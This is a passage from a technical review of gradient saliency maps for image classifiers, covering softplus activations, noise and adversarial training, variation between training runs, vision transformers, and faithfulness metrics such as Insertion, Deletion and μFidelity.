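A large β makes the curve nearly identical to a ReLU, and a small β makes the bend gradual. For the earlier unit with a threshold of 10, softplus with β = 0.9 has a derivative of 0.48 at an input of 9.9 and 0.52 at 10.1, whereas the ReLU's derivative jumps from 0 to 1. Softplus also exactly equals the average output of a ReLU when random noise from a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than a Gaussian) shifts its input. With β = 0.9, this noise has a standard deviation of about 2. Every unit in a softplus network therefore has a kind of averaging built in, and the network's weights adapt to it during training.

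On the small Imagenette network, replacing ReLU with softplus (β = 0.9) reduced the expected frequency of the gradient maps by 48%, from 0.390 to 0.202. SmoothGrad on the ReLU network reduced it by 27%. Applying SmoothGrad to the softplus network lowered the value only slightly further, to 0.196. The choice of attribution method mattered much less on the softplus network, where all the methods tested scored between 0.177 and 0.205.

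The gradient map of the softplus network has an explanation gap of zero by definition. But if someone uses that map to explain an existing ReLU network, there is also a gap between the two networks, which the zero doesn't include.

Expected frequency rose on average as β increased across Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette, with ten random seeds for each. Results varied considerably between runs, and Mehrpanah and colleagues think random initialisation caused this. In further experiments, batch normalisation added a lot of high-frequency content, while skip connections had a slight effect and depth had little. Softplus produced smoother maps in all these variants.

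They call for work to reconcile the skip connection result with the shattered gradients paper, in which skip connections had a large effect. The two findings needn't conflict, because shattering concerns gradients across different inputs, not across neighbouring pixels in one map.

The loss of accuracy is harder to judge. The 60% cap on validation accuracy for Imagenette is low for ten classes, and other researchers have trained ResNet18s to 87–89% on the same dataset. When Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the cap and trained for about 200 epochs (passes through the training images), the smoothest activations gave lower validation accuracy, and the relation between β and the spectra became less clear.

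They interpret the lower accuracy as a result of restricting fine detail. But they also note that ReLU networks have better-established rules for choosing the starting weights and usually converge more easily, so part of the accuracy gap could come from the other networks being harder to train. The halving of expected frequency is best regarded as a result about small, weak classifiers until someone compares fully trained networks of equal accuracy.

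### Noise added during training

SmoothGrad adds noise when computing the map. Adding noise to the training images changes the network's weights, so it can smooth the map even without SmoothGrad.

A linear model trained with squared error shows how. If every training image gets fresh Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ, the expected error for an image x with the correct output y is

E[(w·(x + ε) − y)²] = (w·x − y)² + σ²‖w‖²

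The last term penalises large weights, but its effect differs between patterns of pixels. If the strength of a pattern has variance λ across the training images, training with noise multiplies the weight on that pattern by λ/(λ + σ²). Broad changes in brightness vary a lot between photographs, while fine patterns vary little. If λ is 100σ² for a broad pattern and 0.1σ² for a fine one, the model keeps 99% of the first weight and 9% of the second, so the map of the weights becomes smoother.

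The evidence from real networks is mixed. In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues reported, based on visual comparison, that training with noise made the gradient maps of a digit classifier less speckled, and that combining it with SmoothGrad gave the clearest maps. Mehrpanah and colleagues later measured the spectra of gradient maps after training with Gaussian noise and found a negligible effect. The datasets or the amount of noise could explain the difference. In the linear model, noise has little effect if σ² is well below the variance of the fine patterns.

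### Adversarial training

Instead of perturbing images at random, adversarial training searches at each step for a small change to the image that increases the error as much as possible, then trains the network on the altered image. For a linear classifier, a change of length r can lower the correct score by at most r‖w‖, so it has to achieve a large enough score without large weights. Like training with noise, this discourages reliance on patterns that vary little between images.

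*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared two ordinary ImageNet classifiers with adversarially trained versions, using 1,735 images that all four networks classified correctly. Without any averaging or filtering, the gradient maps of the adversarially trained networks showed recognisable outlines, such as the shape of a goblet, while those of the ordinary networks showed the usual speckle.

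The robust networks' maps were also far more stable. The researchers measured the rank correlation between each image's maps before and after adding noise to the image, and the average was about 36 times higher for the robust networks. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the average for the ordinary networks must have been below 0.03, which means the pixel rankings before and after the noise were almost unrelated.

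The robust networks were much less accurate than the ordinary ones. GoogLeNet's accuracy was 50.94% in the robust version and 68.86% in the ordinary one, and ResNet-50's was 56.25% and 75.59%. With such different accuracies, the robust and ordinary networks can't be using the images in the same way, so clean outlines in a robust network's map are no evidence that the ordinary network relies on outlines.

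Bansal and colleagues found that smoothing can hide this difference. As they increased the number of noisy copies, the SmoothGrad maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 became up to 1.4 times as similar to the robust network's gradient maps. They measured similarity with SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows. Guided backpropagation also raised the average similarity, from 0.239 to 0.377. The researchers warn that users could mistake one classifier for another.

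Some convergence makes sense, because SmoothGrad explains a blurred version of the network, which reacts less to small changes than the original does. But two smooth maps may also get a higher SSIM than a smooth map and a speckled one, even if they highlight different regions. Comparing each SmoothGrad map with robust maps of unrelated images would show how much of the increase is due to smoothness alone.

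*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tests whether the robust maps are also more accurate, using images with known relevant pixels. Each BlockMNIST image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains the same meaningless line pattern in every image. The digit appears at the top or bottom at random.

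Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, so lower accuracy can't explain differences between their maps. Blanking out the meaningless block left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the gradient maps of the ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the robust networks highlighted only the digit. An occlusion map should also highlight only the digit, provided that blanking out the meaningless block changes the scores as little as it changes the predictions.

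Shah and colleagues use the term feature leakage when the map for one image also highlights places where the relevant feature appears in other images. When they always put the digit at the top, the ordinary networks' maps highlighted only the digit. Even with leakage, the derivative is correct, because it measures how sensitive the score is to changes in the image, and drawing part of a digit in the meaningless block could change the score. The map misleads only readers who think it shows what the network used in this image.

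They also trained simple networks on vectors of ten numbers. One of the first five numbers was 1 or −1, which gave the class, and the rest were zero. The ordinary network's gradients were equally large at all five possible positions, whereas an adversarially trained network's gradients were largest at the position that contained the signal.

On real images, where the relevant pixels are unknown, they ranked pixels by the size of the gradient. They then trained some new networks on images showing only the top-ranked pixels and others on images showing only the bottom-ranked pixels. When less than about 40% of the pixels were visible, the top-ranked pixels from ordinary ResNets led to lower accuracy than the bottom-ranked ones on both CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet. For robust ResNets, the top-ranked pixels led to higher accuracy. The new networks may have learned from the shape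 of the visible region, which could favour maps that trace outlines. BlockMNIST therefore provides cleaner evidence, although its images are much simpler than photographs.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with smoothing of the network's feature maps. A blur layer inside the network also smooths the gradient, because backpropagation blurs the derivatives that pass through the layer. Max-pooling or strided layers between the blur and the image can roughen the gradient again, but a blur close to the image removes fine detail that the classifier may need.

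### Differences between training runs

Two networks with the same architecture and training images usually end up with different weights, because training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order. In 2023, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much this affects gradient maps. They trained 30 ResNet18 networks on Imagenette, computed all 30 gradient maps for each image, and found the mean and standard deviation at every pixel. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

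SNR = ‖mean map‖ / ‖map of standard deviations‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. The average was 0.59. Squaring this gives about 0.35 parts of shared signal for every part of variation, so roughly a quarter of the squared length of a typical gradient map is common to the networks. The other three quarters are specific to one training run.

"Initialisation noise" is a slightly misleading name for this variation, because most of it remained when all the networks started from the same weights and only the other randomness in training differed. The ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830, and by the same calculation the shared part rose from about 33% to 41%. Woerl and colleagues say that both the starting weights and the other randomness contribute, and they use the one name for both. The increase in the ratio is also not much larger than the differences between their other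 ResNet18 experiments, in which it ranged from 0.59 to 0.79.

Coarser maps varied too. LIME, which uses only the network's outputs and scores whole superpixels, had ratios between 0.61 and 1.00. Some of its variation comes from its own random sampling, since Bansal and colleagues showed that a new random seed can change LIME's map even for the same network. The rest can't come from speckled derivatives, so the networks themselves must differ. Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer was the most reproducible method, with ratios from 0.82 to 3.17. Woerl and colleagues didn't test occlusion.

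They also varied the architecture, training 20 small networks on Fashion-MNIST for each combination of settings. Wider layers raised the ratio, extra layers lowered it, and adding ReLUs or max-pooling lowered it by a large amount. Max-pooling therefore seems to make maps both rougher and less reproducible. Softplus may affect only the roughness, since Woerl and colleagues report that using it in a VGG19 network made no qualitative difference to their results.

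Averaging the maps of n networks increases the ratio by a factor of √n, so with 30 networks it rises from 0.59 to about 3.2. Because differentiation is linear, the average of the 30 gradients is exactly the gradient of the networks' average score. The clearer map therefore explains an ensemble that averages the scores of the 30 networks.

Whether averaging is useful depends on the purpose. Woerl and colleagues consider a scientist who trains a classifier to discover, for example, which features of a tissue sample predict the course of a disease. For that scientist, the quirks of a single training run are a nuisance that averaging removes. But for someone checking why the network installed at a hospital made a particular decision, those quirks may be the explanation.

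Shah and colleagues argue that variation in the signal's position across training images is enough to produce misplaced highlighting, without any contribution from random initialisation. They prove that, for a simplified version of BlockMNIST, an infinitely wide network can separate the classes with the largest possible margin and still have equally large gradients at every position where the signal could appear.

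Woerl and colleagues compare maps from many networks but don't know which pixels matter, so they can measure how much the maps differ but not whether they are wrong. Two networks may produce different maps because they rely on different parts of the object, in which case both maps could be right. Shah and colleagues know which pixels matter, so they can detect highlighting in the wrong place even if it appears in every network's map.

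Feature leakage should remain after attribution maps are averaged over training runs. If all the networks have learned the same two digits, their gradients in the meaningless block should contain similar digit-like patterns that averaging would not cancel. Training 30 ordinary networks on BlockMNIST and averaging their maps would test this. Any highlighting of the meaningless block that remained in the average would be consistent with leakage, while any that disappeared would be training noise.

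### Vision transformers

A typical vision transformer divides a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and converts each into a list of numbers, called an embedding. This step is equivalent to a convolution with 16-pixel filters and a stride of 16, so every pixel falls under exactly one window. For the pixel at position o in patch p, the derivative of the score is

∂S/∂x(p, o) = Σ_d E_d(o) · g_d(p)

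where E_d(o) is the weight of embedding filter d at that position, and g_d(p) is the derivative of the score with respect to the d-th number in the patch's embedding. The filters are the same for every patch, and only the g values differ.

If the filters are smooth, the gradient map is smooth inside each patch, but it can jump at the border between two patches, where the g values change. These jumps form a grid with lines every 16 pixels, or 14 cycles per image, instead of the two-pixel checkerboard of a strided convolution. If the g values are similar across patches, the same small texture also repeats throughout the map.

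The attention layers determine how much information each patch passes to the others. A patch that strongly influences many others can have a large derivative while its neighbour has a small one, which makes whole blocks of the map bright or dark. *DAVE* (2026), which presents an attribution method for vision transformers, also identifies patch embedding and attention as sources of artefacts in pixel-level maps.

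Expected frequency may understate these artefacts, because the waves that make up a grid run horizontally and vertically, and averaging the spectrum over all directions dilutes them. A transformer with a low expected frequency may therefore still have grid artefacts in its attribution maps.

SmoothGrad does little to remove the grid because the patch borders are in the same place in every noisy copy. One could instead shift the image by a few pixels, compute the gradient, shift the map back, and average the maps over many such shifts. This would spread the jumps out because the borders would fall on different parts of the picture each time. The averaged map would explain the transformer's average score over the shifted images.

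## Tests of whether the scattered pixels carry information

Pooling, striding and ReLUs all affect how speckled a gradient map looks, but knowing this isn't enough to tell whether the speckle is informative. One view is that the speckle is an artefact that can be removed without losing information. The opposing view is that it accurately reflects what the network responds to, even if it is hard to interpret. Both sides accept that backpropagation computes the derivatives correctly, but they disagree about what a reader can infer from them about the decision.

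Part of the disagreement comes from confusing sensitivity with contribution. Suppose a network's score is the number of white pixels in a 10 × 10 image, where 30 pixels are white and the rest are black. The score has a derivative of 1 with respect to every pixel, because switching any pixel between black and white changes the count by one. Covering each pixel in turn with a one-pixel black patch gives a nonzero occlusion score only for the 30 white ones. Both maps are correct, because the gradient map shows where a change would alter the count, while the occlusion map shows which pixels currently contribute to it.

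### A random patch in the corner

Kim and colleagues tested the truthful view in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019). They replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random values between 0 and 1, which covers about a tenth of a 32 × 32 image. A small convolutional network trained on these images reached a test accuracy of 73.1%, compared with 74.6% for the same network trained on intact images.

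The patch contained nothing that could help distinguish a cat from a lorry, but the gradient maps were nonzero there across the test images. Only the 8 × 8 pixels nearest the corner count as evidence, because the first layer's 3 × 3 filters can combine pixels nearer the patch's edge with real image content. Kim and colleagues conclude that gradient maps can be misleading, but add that this doesn't mean all the speckle is irrelevant.

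This conclusion depends on whether every image had the same patch. When Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment to compare attribution methods, they used one patch for all images. They don't say whether they did so in the original experiment, but they describe the two experiments as alike.

In a linear model with score w·x + v·p, where p holds the 100 patch values and v their weights, each step of gradient descent changes v by a multiple of p. If p is always the same, v can change only along p, and its components in the 99 directions orthogonal to p keep their random starting values. The map of v is therefore speckled, but it is accurate, because replacing p with a new patch p′ would change the score by exactly v·(p′ − p), the amount calculated from the map.

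If every image had a fresh random patch, the expected squared error would include the extra term ‖v‖²/12, because a uniform random value between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12. Training would push v towards zero. If the network still had large derivatives in the corner after such training, it would have failed to learn to ignore the noise despite thousands of examples.

A network can be sensitive to a patch that is useless for the task. If the patch is the same in every training image, training does not teach the network to ignore changes in that corner. One could test for this sensitivity by replacing the patch in the test images with a different one and checking whether the predictions change. If they did, the gradient map would have correctly indicated this sensitivity.

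Occlusion wouldn't avoid this problem. No training image had a grey square in that corner, so adding one might change the score, and the occlusion map might highlight the patch too.

Nonzero attribution is also an easy standard to meet, because almost no trained network has derivatives of exactly zero. Kim and colleagues' comparison between methods is more useful. They added up the absolute attribution inside the patch and found little for DeepLIFT and their own method, but non-trivial amounts for SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and the remaining methods. If the highlighting came from fixed weights, one would expect it to remain after SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies, as it did.

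### Hiding object and background features

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the background, where speckle often appears, matters to the network's decision. They outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, ten per class. Then they hid activations in the network's intermediate layers, a few at a time and in random order, either only at object positions or only at background positions. After each step they measured the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other nine classes. They averaged the results over 50 random orders.

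Hiding object features changed the margin more than hiding background features. The measurement probably overstates the background's importance, because hidden-layer positions just outside an object's outline also receive information from inside it.

But a smaller effect isn't zero. The experiment also treats the background as a whole, so it can't show whether the background pixels that look bright in a gradient map matter more than their dark neighbours. It doesn't test speckle on the object itself.

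### Rectified Gradient

Kim and colleagues argue that the speckle appears because the network fails to discard background features. In a ReLU network, a pixel has a nonzero derivative only if at least one chain of active units connects it to the output. If background features activate units about as often as object features do, background pixels stay connected and get nonzero derivatives too. Kim and colleagues based this on visual inspection of feature maps, where the network seemed to keep both kinds of feature equally often, and left the counting to later work.

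They also traced gradients backwards through Inception V4, a large ImageNet classifier. Background derivatives were relatively small in the upper layers and grew towards the input. They attribute this growth to repeated multiplication, but multiplication alone would enlarge the object's derivatives as well, so something else must spread the background derivatives or enlarge them more. The scattering at max-pooling and strided layers is a plausible cause.

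Their remedy, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, blocks weak contributions at every layer instead of cleaning up the finished map. Let a be a unit's activation and R the gradient arriving from the layer above. Ordinary backpropagation passes R on if a > 0. RectGrad passes it on only if

a · R > τ

where the threshold τ is a chosen percentile of the products a·R in that layer. At the input, the method multiplies the result by the image and sets negative values to zero.

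The table uses an example from the paper, with four units and a threshold that only the largest product exceeds.

| Activation a | Gradient R | Product a·R | Ordinary backpropagation passes | RectGrad passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −100 | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| 0 | 1000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third unit has by far the largest effect on the output, but RectGrad drops it because the effect is negative. Kim and colleagues intend this because they want evidence for the predicted class, but it means the map can't show evidence against that class.

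Much of what a RectGrad map shows depends on the threshold. For photographs of a cabbage butterfly, maps made with threshold percentiles between 20 and 80 looked much the same, probably because most activations are zero and the threshold stays near zero. In that range, RectGrad is close to guided backpropagation multiplied by the image. Between 80 and 90, the maps showed the butterfly along with flowers or grass, and above 95 they showed mainly the spots on its wing. The network made the same decision each time, so the narrowing from flowers to wing spots comes from the threshold.

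RectGrad maps had the lowest total variation and the least attribution on the background of all the methods tested. This is weak support, because a method that sets most derivatives to zero tends to do well on both.

A retraining test is more informative. Kim and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels in all CIFAR-10 images with a constant, trained new networks on the altered images, and measured their accuracy. They repeated this for five fractions of the pixels, from 10% to 90%, and summarised the accuracies as the area under a curve. A lower area means that the replaced pixels were more useful to the new networks. The gradient map scored 0.557, a random ranking 0.556, SmoothGrad 0.554 and RectGrad 0.539. When they instead replaced the lowest-ranked pixels, which should do little harm, RectGrad's loss score was 0.338, compared with 0.444 for the random ranking and 0.446 for the gradient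 map.

By this measure, the order of pixels in a gradient map was no more useful than a random order. But the test trains new networks, so it measures which pixels are useful for learning the task, not which ones the original network used. The shape of the replaced region may also give the new networks clues, as in the retraining test by Shah and colleagues.

### Digits beside an uninformative block

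Shah and colleagues (2021) came closer to separating sensitivity from error with their BlockMNIST images. The gradient maps of ordinary networks highlighted a meaningless block that contributed almost nothing to the predictions, while the maps of adversarially trained networks did not.

Another of their measurements suggests that the highlighting in the meaningless block reflects a real sensitivity, because the gradient maps matched where each network could read digits. They trained networks on images in which the digit was always at the top, then tested them on images with the digit at the bottom. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 55%, barely better than guessing, so these networks had not learned to read digits at the bottom. Their gradient maps were dark there. Networks trained on digits in both positions could read both, and their maps were bright in both.

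Shah and colleagues accept this reading in an appendix, but object that people would assume a highlighted block is relevant to the image they are looking at.

Their theorem describes an idealised classifier on a simplified version of these images. The classifier's gradient is equally large at every possible signal position and exactly zero in the blocks where the signal never appears, even though those blocks contain random noise.

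The nonzero derivatives in the CIFAR-10 patch do not necessarily contradict the theorem, because the experiment did not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem describes the end point of unlimited training for an infinitely wide network that sees fresh noise in every example. Kim and colleagues trained a small network for 20 epochs, and their patch was fixed, so there was no changing noise for the network to learn to ignore.

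The BlockMNIST experiment shows that a gradient map can highlight something irrelevant to the current image for an understandable reason. But the highlighting in the meaningless block resembles digits, not the pixel-to-pixel speckle that people usually complain about, so the experiment doesn't establish that ordinary speckle has the same explanation.

### A network built by hand

Tests that use planted features are limited because the network may not use those features. In *AttributionLab*, for example, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, one per class, each with a large object in the centre and a smaller one near the edge. The network classified both images correctly. It was still right every time when shown only the edge objects, but did no better than guessing when shown only the central ones. An attribution map that ignored the central object would therefore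 have been correct, but would have been marked wrong in a comparison with the planted features.

They therefore set the weights by hand. Their main network finds the most common colour among several coloured shapes on a dark background. For each target colour (R, G, B), a few ReLUs compute

C(r, g, b) = max(0, 1 − |r − R| − |g − G| − |b − B|)

for pixel values close to the target, and zero otherwise. (This is a compact form of their layers.) The result is 1 if the pixel has exactly the target colour and 0 if any channel is off by a whole unit. Later layers add up the results to get one count per colour.

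The correct attribution map for this network is itself speckled. Each pixel inside a shape has a one in two chance of having the shape's colour, and is otherwise the background colour. Pixels of the winning colour count for the decision, pixels of other colours count against it, and background pixels don't matter. Relevant and irrelevant pixels therefore lie side by side, and no smooth map can be correct in detail. To be fair to Grad-CAM and two other coarse methods, Zhang and colleagues compared them with a blurred version of the correct map.

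They scored maps by precision (how much of the attribution lies on relevant pixels) and recall (how much of the relevant area it covers), and required a combined F1 score of at least 0.5. Integrated Gradients and occlusion both failed with a black baseline, (0, 0, 0), but passed when the baseline was the background colour, (20, 20, 20).

People can barely tell these two shades apart. Zhang and colleagues added units that respond unpredictably to any colour outside the design, to imitate how trained networks behave on unfamiliar images. A black square triggers these units even when it covers a whole patch, so the occlusion score partly measures the reaction to black.

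In a simpler version, the network counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30. Integrated Gradients had near-perfect precision and recall on almost every image and ranked above occlusion, which used 5 × 5 patches. In shapes where white and black pixels are randomly mixed, occlusion with patches that size inevitably spreads attribution over both.

Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradient by the difference from the baseline, which is zero at every black pixel, so this success should not be credited to the gradient. Copying the image without using the network would also have produced a perfect map. Guided backpropagation, which has no such multiplication, found most of the white pixels but also marked black ones in the same shapes.

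Zhang and colleagues don't score the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, but their results can be worked out from the formula for C. For the raw count of one colour, without the units that react to unfamiliar colours, C peaks when a pixel has exactly the right colour, with a slope of 1 on one side of the peak and −1 on the other. Software usually sets the derivative of a ReLU at zero to zero, which with these layers gives a derivative of 1 in each channel. All other pixels get 0, so the gradient map marks exactly the right pixels. The sign is meaningless, though, because making one of those pixels either brighter or darker would lower the count.

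SmoothGrad loses these pixels because the peak is symmetric, so positive and negative slopes cancel in the average. Also, with 10% noise, only about one noisy copy in 200,000 leaves a given pixel close enough to its colour to have any derivative, so a map from 50 copies would be almost blank.

No trained classifier is likely to depend on exact colour values like this, but the calculation shows that smoothing can erase a correct speckled map. A cleaner picture therefore isn't evidence that smoothing removed only noise. Zhang and colleagues caution that a method that passes on their network may still fail on others, although failing on theirs is enough to show that it isn't reliable for every network.

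### Predicting small changes in the output

Muzellec and colleagues (2024) tried to measure directly what the fine detail contributes. If a gradient describes a network well, it should predict how the score changes when the image changes by a small amount ε:

S(x + ε) ≈ S(x) + ε·∇S(x)

They computed the error of this prediction with the full gradient, then with more and more of its high frequencies removed. The strongest filter had a cut-off of 5, which leaves only very broad patterns. For comparison, they also used gradients that should contain no useful information, including all zeros, uniform noise and the real gradient with its pixels shuffled.

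On a ResNet50, the filtered gradients predicted the score almost as well as the full gradient did. On ConvNeXt and a ViT, the zero and shuffled gradients gave errors about ten times as large as those from the most heavily filtered gradient. Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the high-frequency content is "non-informative and can be considered as noise".

Whether this follows depends on the perturbations ε, and they don't say how they chose them. Split the gradient g into a low-frequency part and a high-frequency part. The predicted change is then

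ε·g = ε·g_low + ε·g_high

Filtering removes the last term. If ε is a broad, smooth pattern, that term is zero no matter how strong g_high is, because waves of different frequencies cancel when multiplied and summed over the image. A test that uses only smooth perturbations can therefore miss a large effect, as the fabric classifier with alternating weights of +1 and −1 shows. Making the whole image slightly brighter doesn't change the classifier's score, and the filtered gradient, which is zero, predicts this correctly. Making the light threads brighter by 0.01 and the dark ones darker by 0.01 raises the score of a 224 × 224 image by about 502. The full gradient predicts this rise, but the filtered gradient still predicts no change.

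The results for the comparison gradients give some indication of what ε was like.

| Perturbation | Heavily filtered gradient | Shuffled gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Same shift in every pixel | As accurate as the full gradient | As accurate as the full gradient |
| Very smooth pattern | Almost as accurate | Inaccurate |
| Independent noise in every pixel | Inaccurate, if the gradient is mostly fine detail | Inaccurate |
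| Reported result | Almost as accurate | Inaccurate |

A uniform shift doesn't fit, because shuffling leaves the sum of the derivatives unchanged. Independent noise fits only if the gradient has very little fine detail. The typical size of the lost term ε·g_high then depends on the power of g_high, so the zero gradient can have ten times the error of the filtered one only if the high frequencies hold at most 1% of the gradient's power. A cut-off of 5 keeps roughly 25 of 50,176 frequencies, so the waves it keeps would have to be about 450 times as strong as the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the strong high frequencies that Muzellec and colleagues found in the same kind of network. Smooth perturbations seem the likelier explanation, and they can't reveal sensitivity to fine detail.

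By the definition of a derivative, moving the image a short enough distance along g_high changes the score at the rate ‖g_high‖, so no experiment is needed for small steps. The open questions are how far the image can move before this prediction fails, and whether changes of this kind occur in real photographs.

An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that the prediction can hold for changes large enough to matter. To check whether RectGrad's maps depend on the class, they altered ImageNet photographs with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount (here 0.01), according to the sign of a gradient. The resulting pattern of changes is about as speckled as a gradient map. People couldn't see the difference, but the network's predicted class changed. The pattern also contains some low frequencies, so the experiment doesn't prove that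 the fine detail caused the change in class.

A fairer Taylor test would use perturbations of equal size from separate frequency bands, including some along g_high. If the full gradient predicted the effect of the high-frequency perturbations no better than assuming no effect, at any useful size, the case that the speckle is noise would be much stronger.

### Artefact or network structure

In 2025, Mehrpanah and colleagues argued that the high-frequency variation reflects how the network works, since ReLU networks respond abruptly and sometimes rely on single pixels. In their main supporting experiment, training a small network with softplus roughly halved the expected frequency of its gradient maps. They object to smoothing after training because it replaces the network with a surrogate of unknown accuracy and could give very different networks the same explanation.

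Like Muzellec and colleagues, Mehrpanah and colleagues trace the roughness to the network's design. Muzellec and colleagues call it an artefact because max-pooling and striding produce it even without training, while Mehrpanah and colleagues call it structure because the network's responses really are that abrupt. For example, when a max-pooling layer gives the whole derivative to one pixel, the derivative is accurate because the layer's output currently depends on that pixel alone.

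The two groups also measure the loss from smoothing differently. The Taylor test measures changes in the score, while the explanation gap measures changes in the gradient. Mehrpanah and colleagues show that the explanation gap multiplies the lost power at frequency ω by ω², where frequency describes how the score varies with pixel brightness. For the earlier score sin(x) + 0.01·sin(100x), removing the ripple changes the score by at most 0.01 but the derivative by as much as 1. This ripple is negligible when asking which part of a photograph the classifier needed, but it matters when asking whether an attacker could exploit tiny changes, because a sum of such ripples over 50,000 pixels may be large.

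Mehrpanah and colleagues hypothesize that some of the high-frequency power comes from the network's reliance on the edges of objects, which would make it useful information. Changing the network to use softplus changes the speckle, but this doesn't show that the bright pixels mark features the network has learned. Gradient maps of untrained networks are about as rough as those of trained ones, so speckle can accurately represent the gradient without reflecting anything learned.

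## Automated scores before and after smoothing

Even if the speckle reflects real sensitivities, a smoother map might better identify the pixels that a decision depends on. Researchers can test this without human judges by using automated scores, which usually measure how the network's output changes when the image is altered according to the map. Different scores often give conflicting results for the same map, partly because of how researchers calculate them.

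### Insertion and Deletion

The Insertion and Deletion scores come from the 2018 paper that introduced RISE. Both start from the same ranking:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. For Deletion, start with the intact image and replace the top-ranked pixels with a baseline value, a few at a time. Note the class probability after each step.
3. For Insertion, start with an image that contains only the baseline value, and restore the original pixels in the same order.
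4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels changed. Each score is the area under its curve.

A good map should have a low Deletion score and a high Insertion score. Muzellec and colleagues subtract the first from the second to get the faithfulness score. Here is an invented example with four steps:

| Pixels changed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, Deletion | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
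| Probability, Insertion | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives areas of 0.225 and 0.6, so the faithfulness score is 0.375.

The scores depend only on the order of the pixels, so multiplying a map by ten doesn't change them. Reversing the order swaps the deletion and insertion scores. For example, deleting the lowest-ranked quarter of the pixels produces the same image as inserting the highest-ranked three quarters. The swap changes the sign of the faithfulness score. Because a random order is as likely as its reverse, the faithfulness score should average zero over random orders.

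### μFidelity and stability

μFidelity uses the values in the map as well as their order. It replaces a random set of pixels with the baseline value, notes the fall in the class score, and adds up the attribution in the set. After many random sets, the score is the correlation between the falls and the totals.

The stability score measures the distance between the maps of an image and of a slightly noisy copy, without removing any pixels. Some researchers compute this distance for several noisy copies and report the largest value, called max-sensitivity. A method that always produced a blank map would get a perfect score in both versions.

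### Scores on a ResNet50

In 2024, Muzellec and colleagues scored 13 attribution methods on 1,280 ImageNet images. In the table, "filtered" means they applied FORGrad, their low-pass filter for gradients. The second column gives scores from the same faithfulness test with random noise instead of zero as the baseline value. The last column gives the computing time for 100 maps.

| Method | Faithfulness | Faithfulness, noise baseline | μFidelity | Stability (lower is better) | Seconds |
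|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Gradient map, filtered | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 42.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, filtered | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 41.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 46.6 |
| SmoothGrad, filtered | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 48.3 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.003 | 42.1 |
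| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.003 | 41.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 5.24 |
| Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 368 |
| HSIC | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 456 |
| Sobol | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 578 |
| RISE | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 626 |

Occlusion's faithfulness score is only slightly higher than the raw gradient's, 0.20 against 0.18, although its maps are far smoother and take about 470 times as long to compute. This small lead is doubtful, because another table in the same paper gives occlusion 0.17 on the same network. On the ViT the two methods tie at 0.09, and on ConvNeXt occlusion scores 0.05 and the raw gradient −0.01. Smoothness alone therefore doesn't ensure a good score.

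RISE scores twice as high as occlusion, though both produce smooth maps. Muzellec and colleagues point out that occlusion covers one region at a time, so it misses interactions between regions, whereas RISE and Sobol mask several at once. This fits the earlier example of saturation with two redundant inputs.

Spatially filtering a single gradient map raises its score by 0.10 and takes 14% more time. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input, raises the score by only 0.05 and takes 60 times as long.

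### The choice of baseline

Changing the baseline value from zero to noise rearranges the ranking. VarGrad drops from 0.36, above Sobol, to 0.16, below occlusion. SquareGrad drops by about as much, and Integrated Gradients falls to 0.06. Grad-CAM, occlusion and Sobol hardly change. (The separate Insertion and Deletion scores for the gradient map under noise give 0.19, not the listed 0.17, but either value is close to occlusion's.)

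Integrated Gradients may have fallen because its own baseline no longer matched the test's once the test used noise. The method multiplies by each pixel's difference from its own baseline, so if that baseline was also zero, it gave no attribution to pixels that the zero-baseline test leaves unchanged. This doesn't explain VarGrad's fall, since VarGrad doesn't multiply by that difference.

Removal tests may also favour methods that themselves remove pixels. Muzellec and colleagues suggest this is one reason perturbation-based methods tend to do better, citing occlusion and Deletion as an example. Occlusion is an odd example because it scores only 0.20. RISE fits better, because it rates pixels by the class score when random parts of the image are visible, and Insertion also measures the network's output on partly visible images. RISE has the highest faithfulness score with a zero baseline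 but the lowest μFidelity of all 13 methods.

### Does μFidelity favour speckle?

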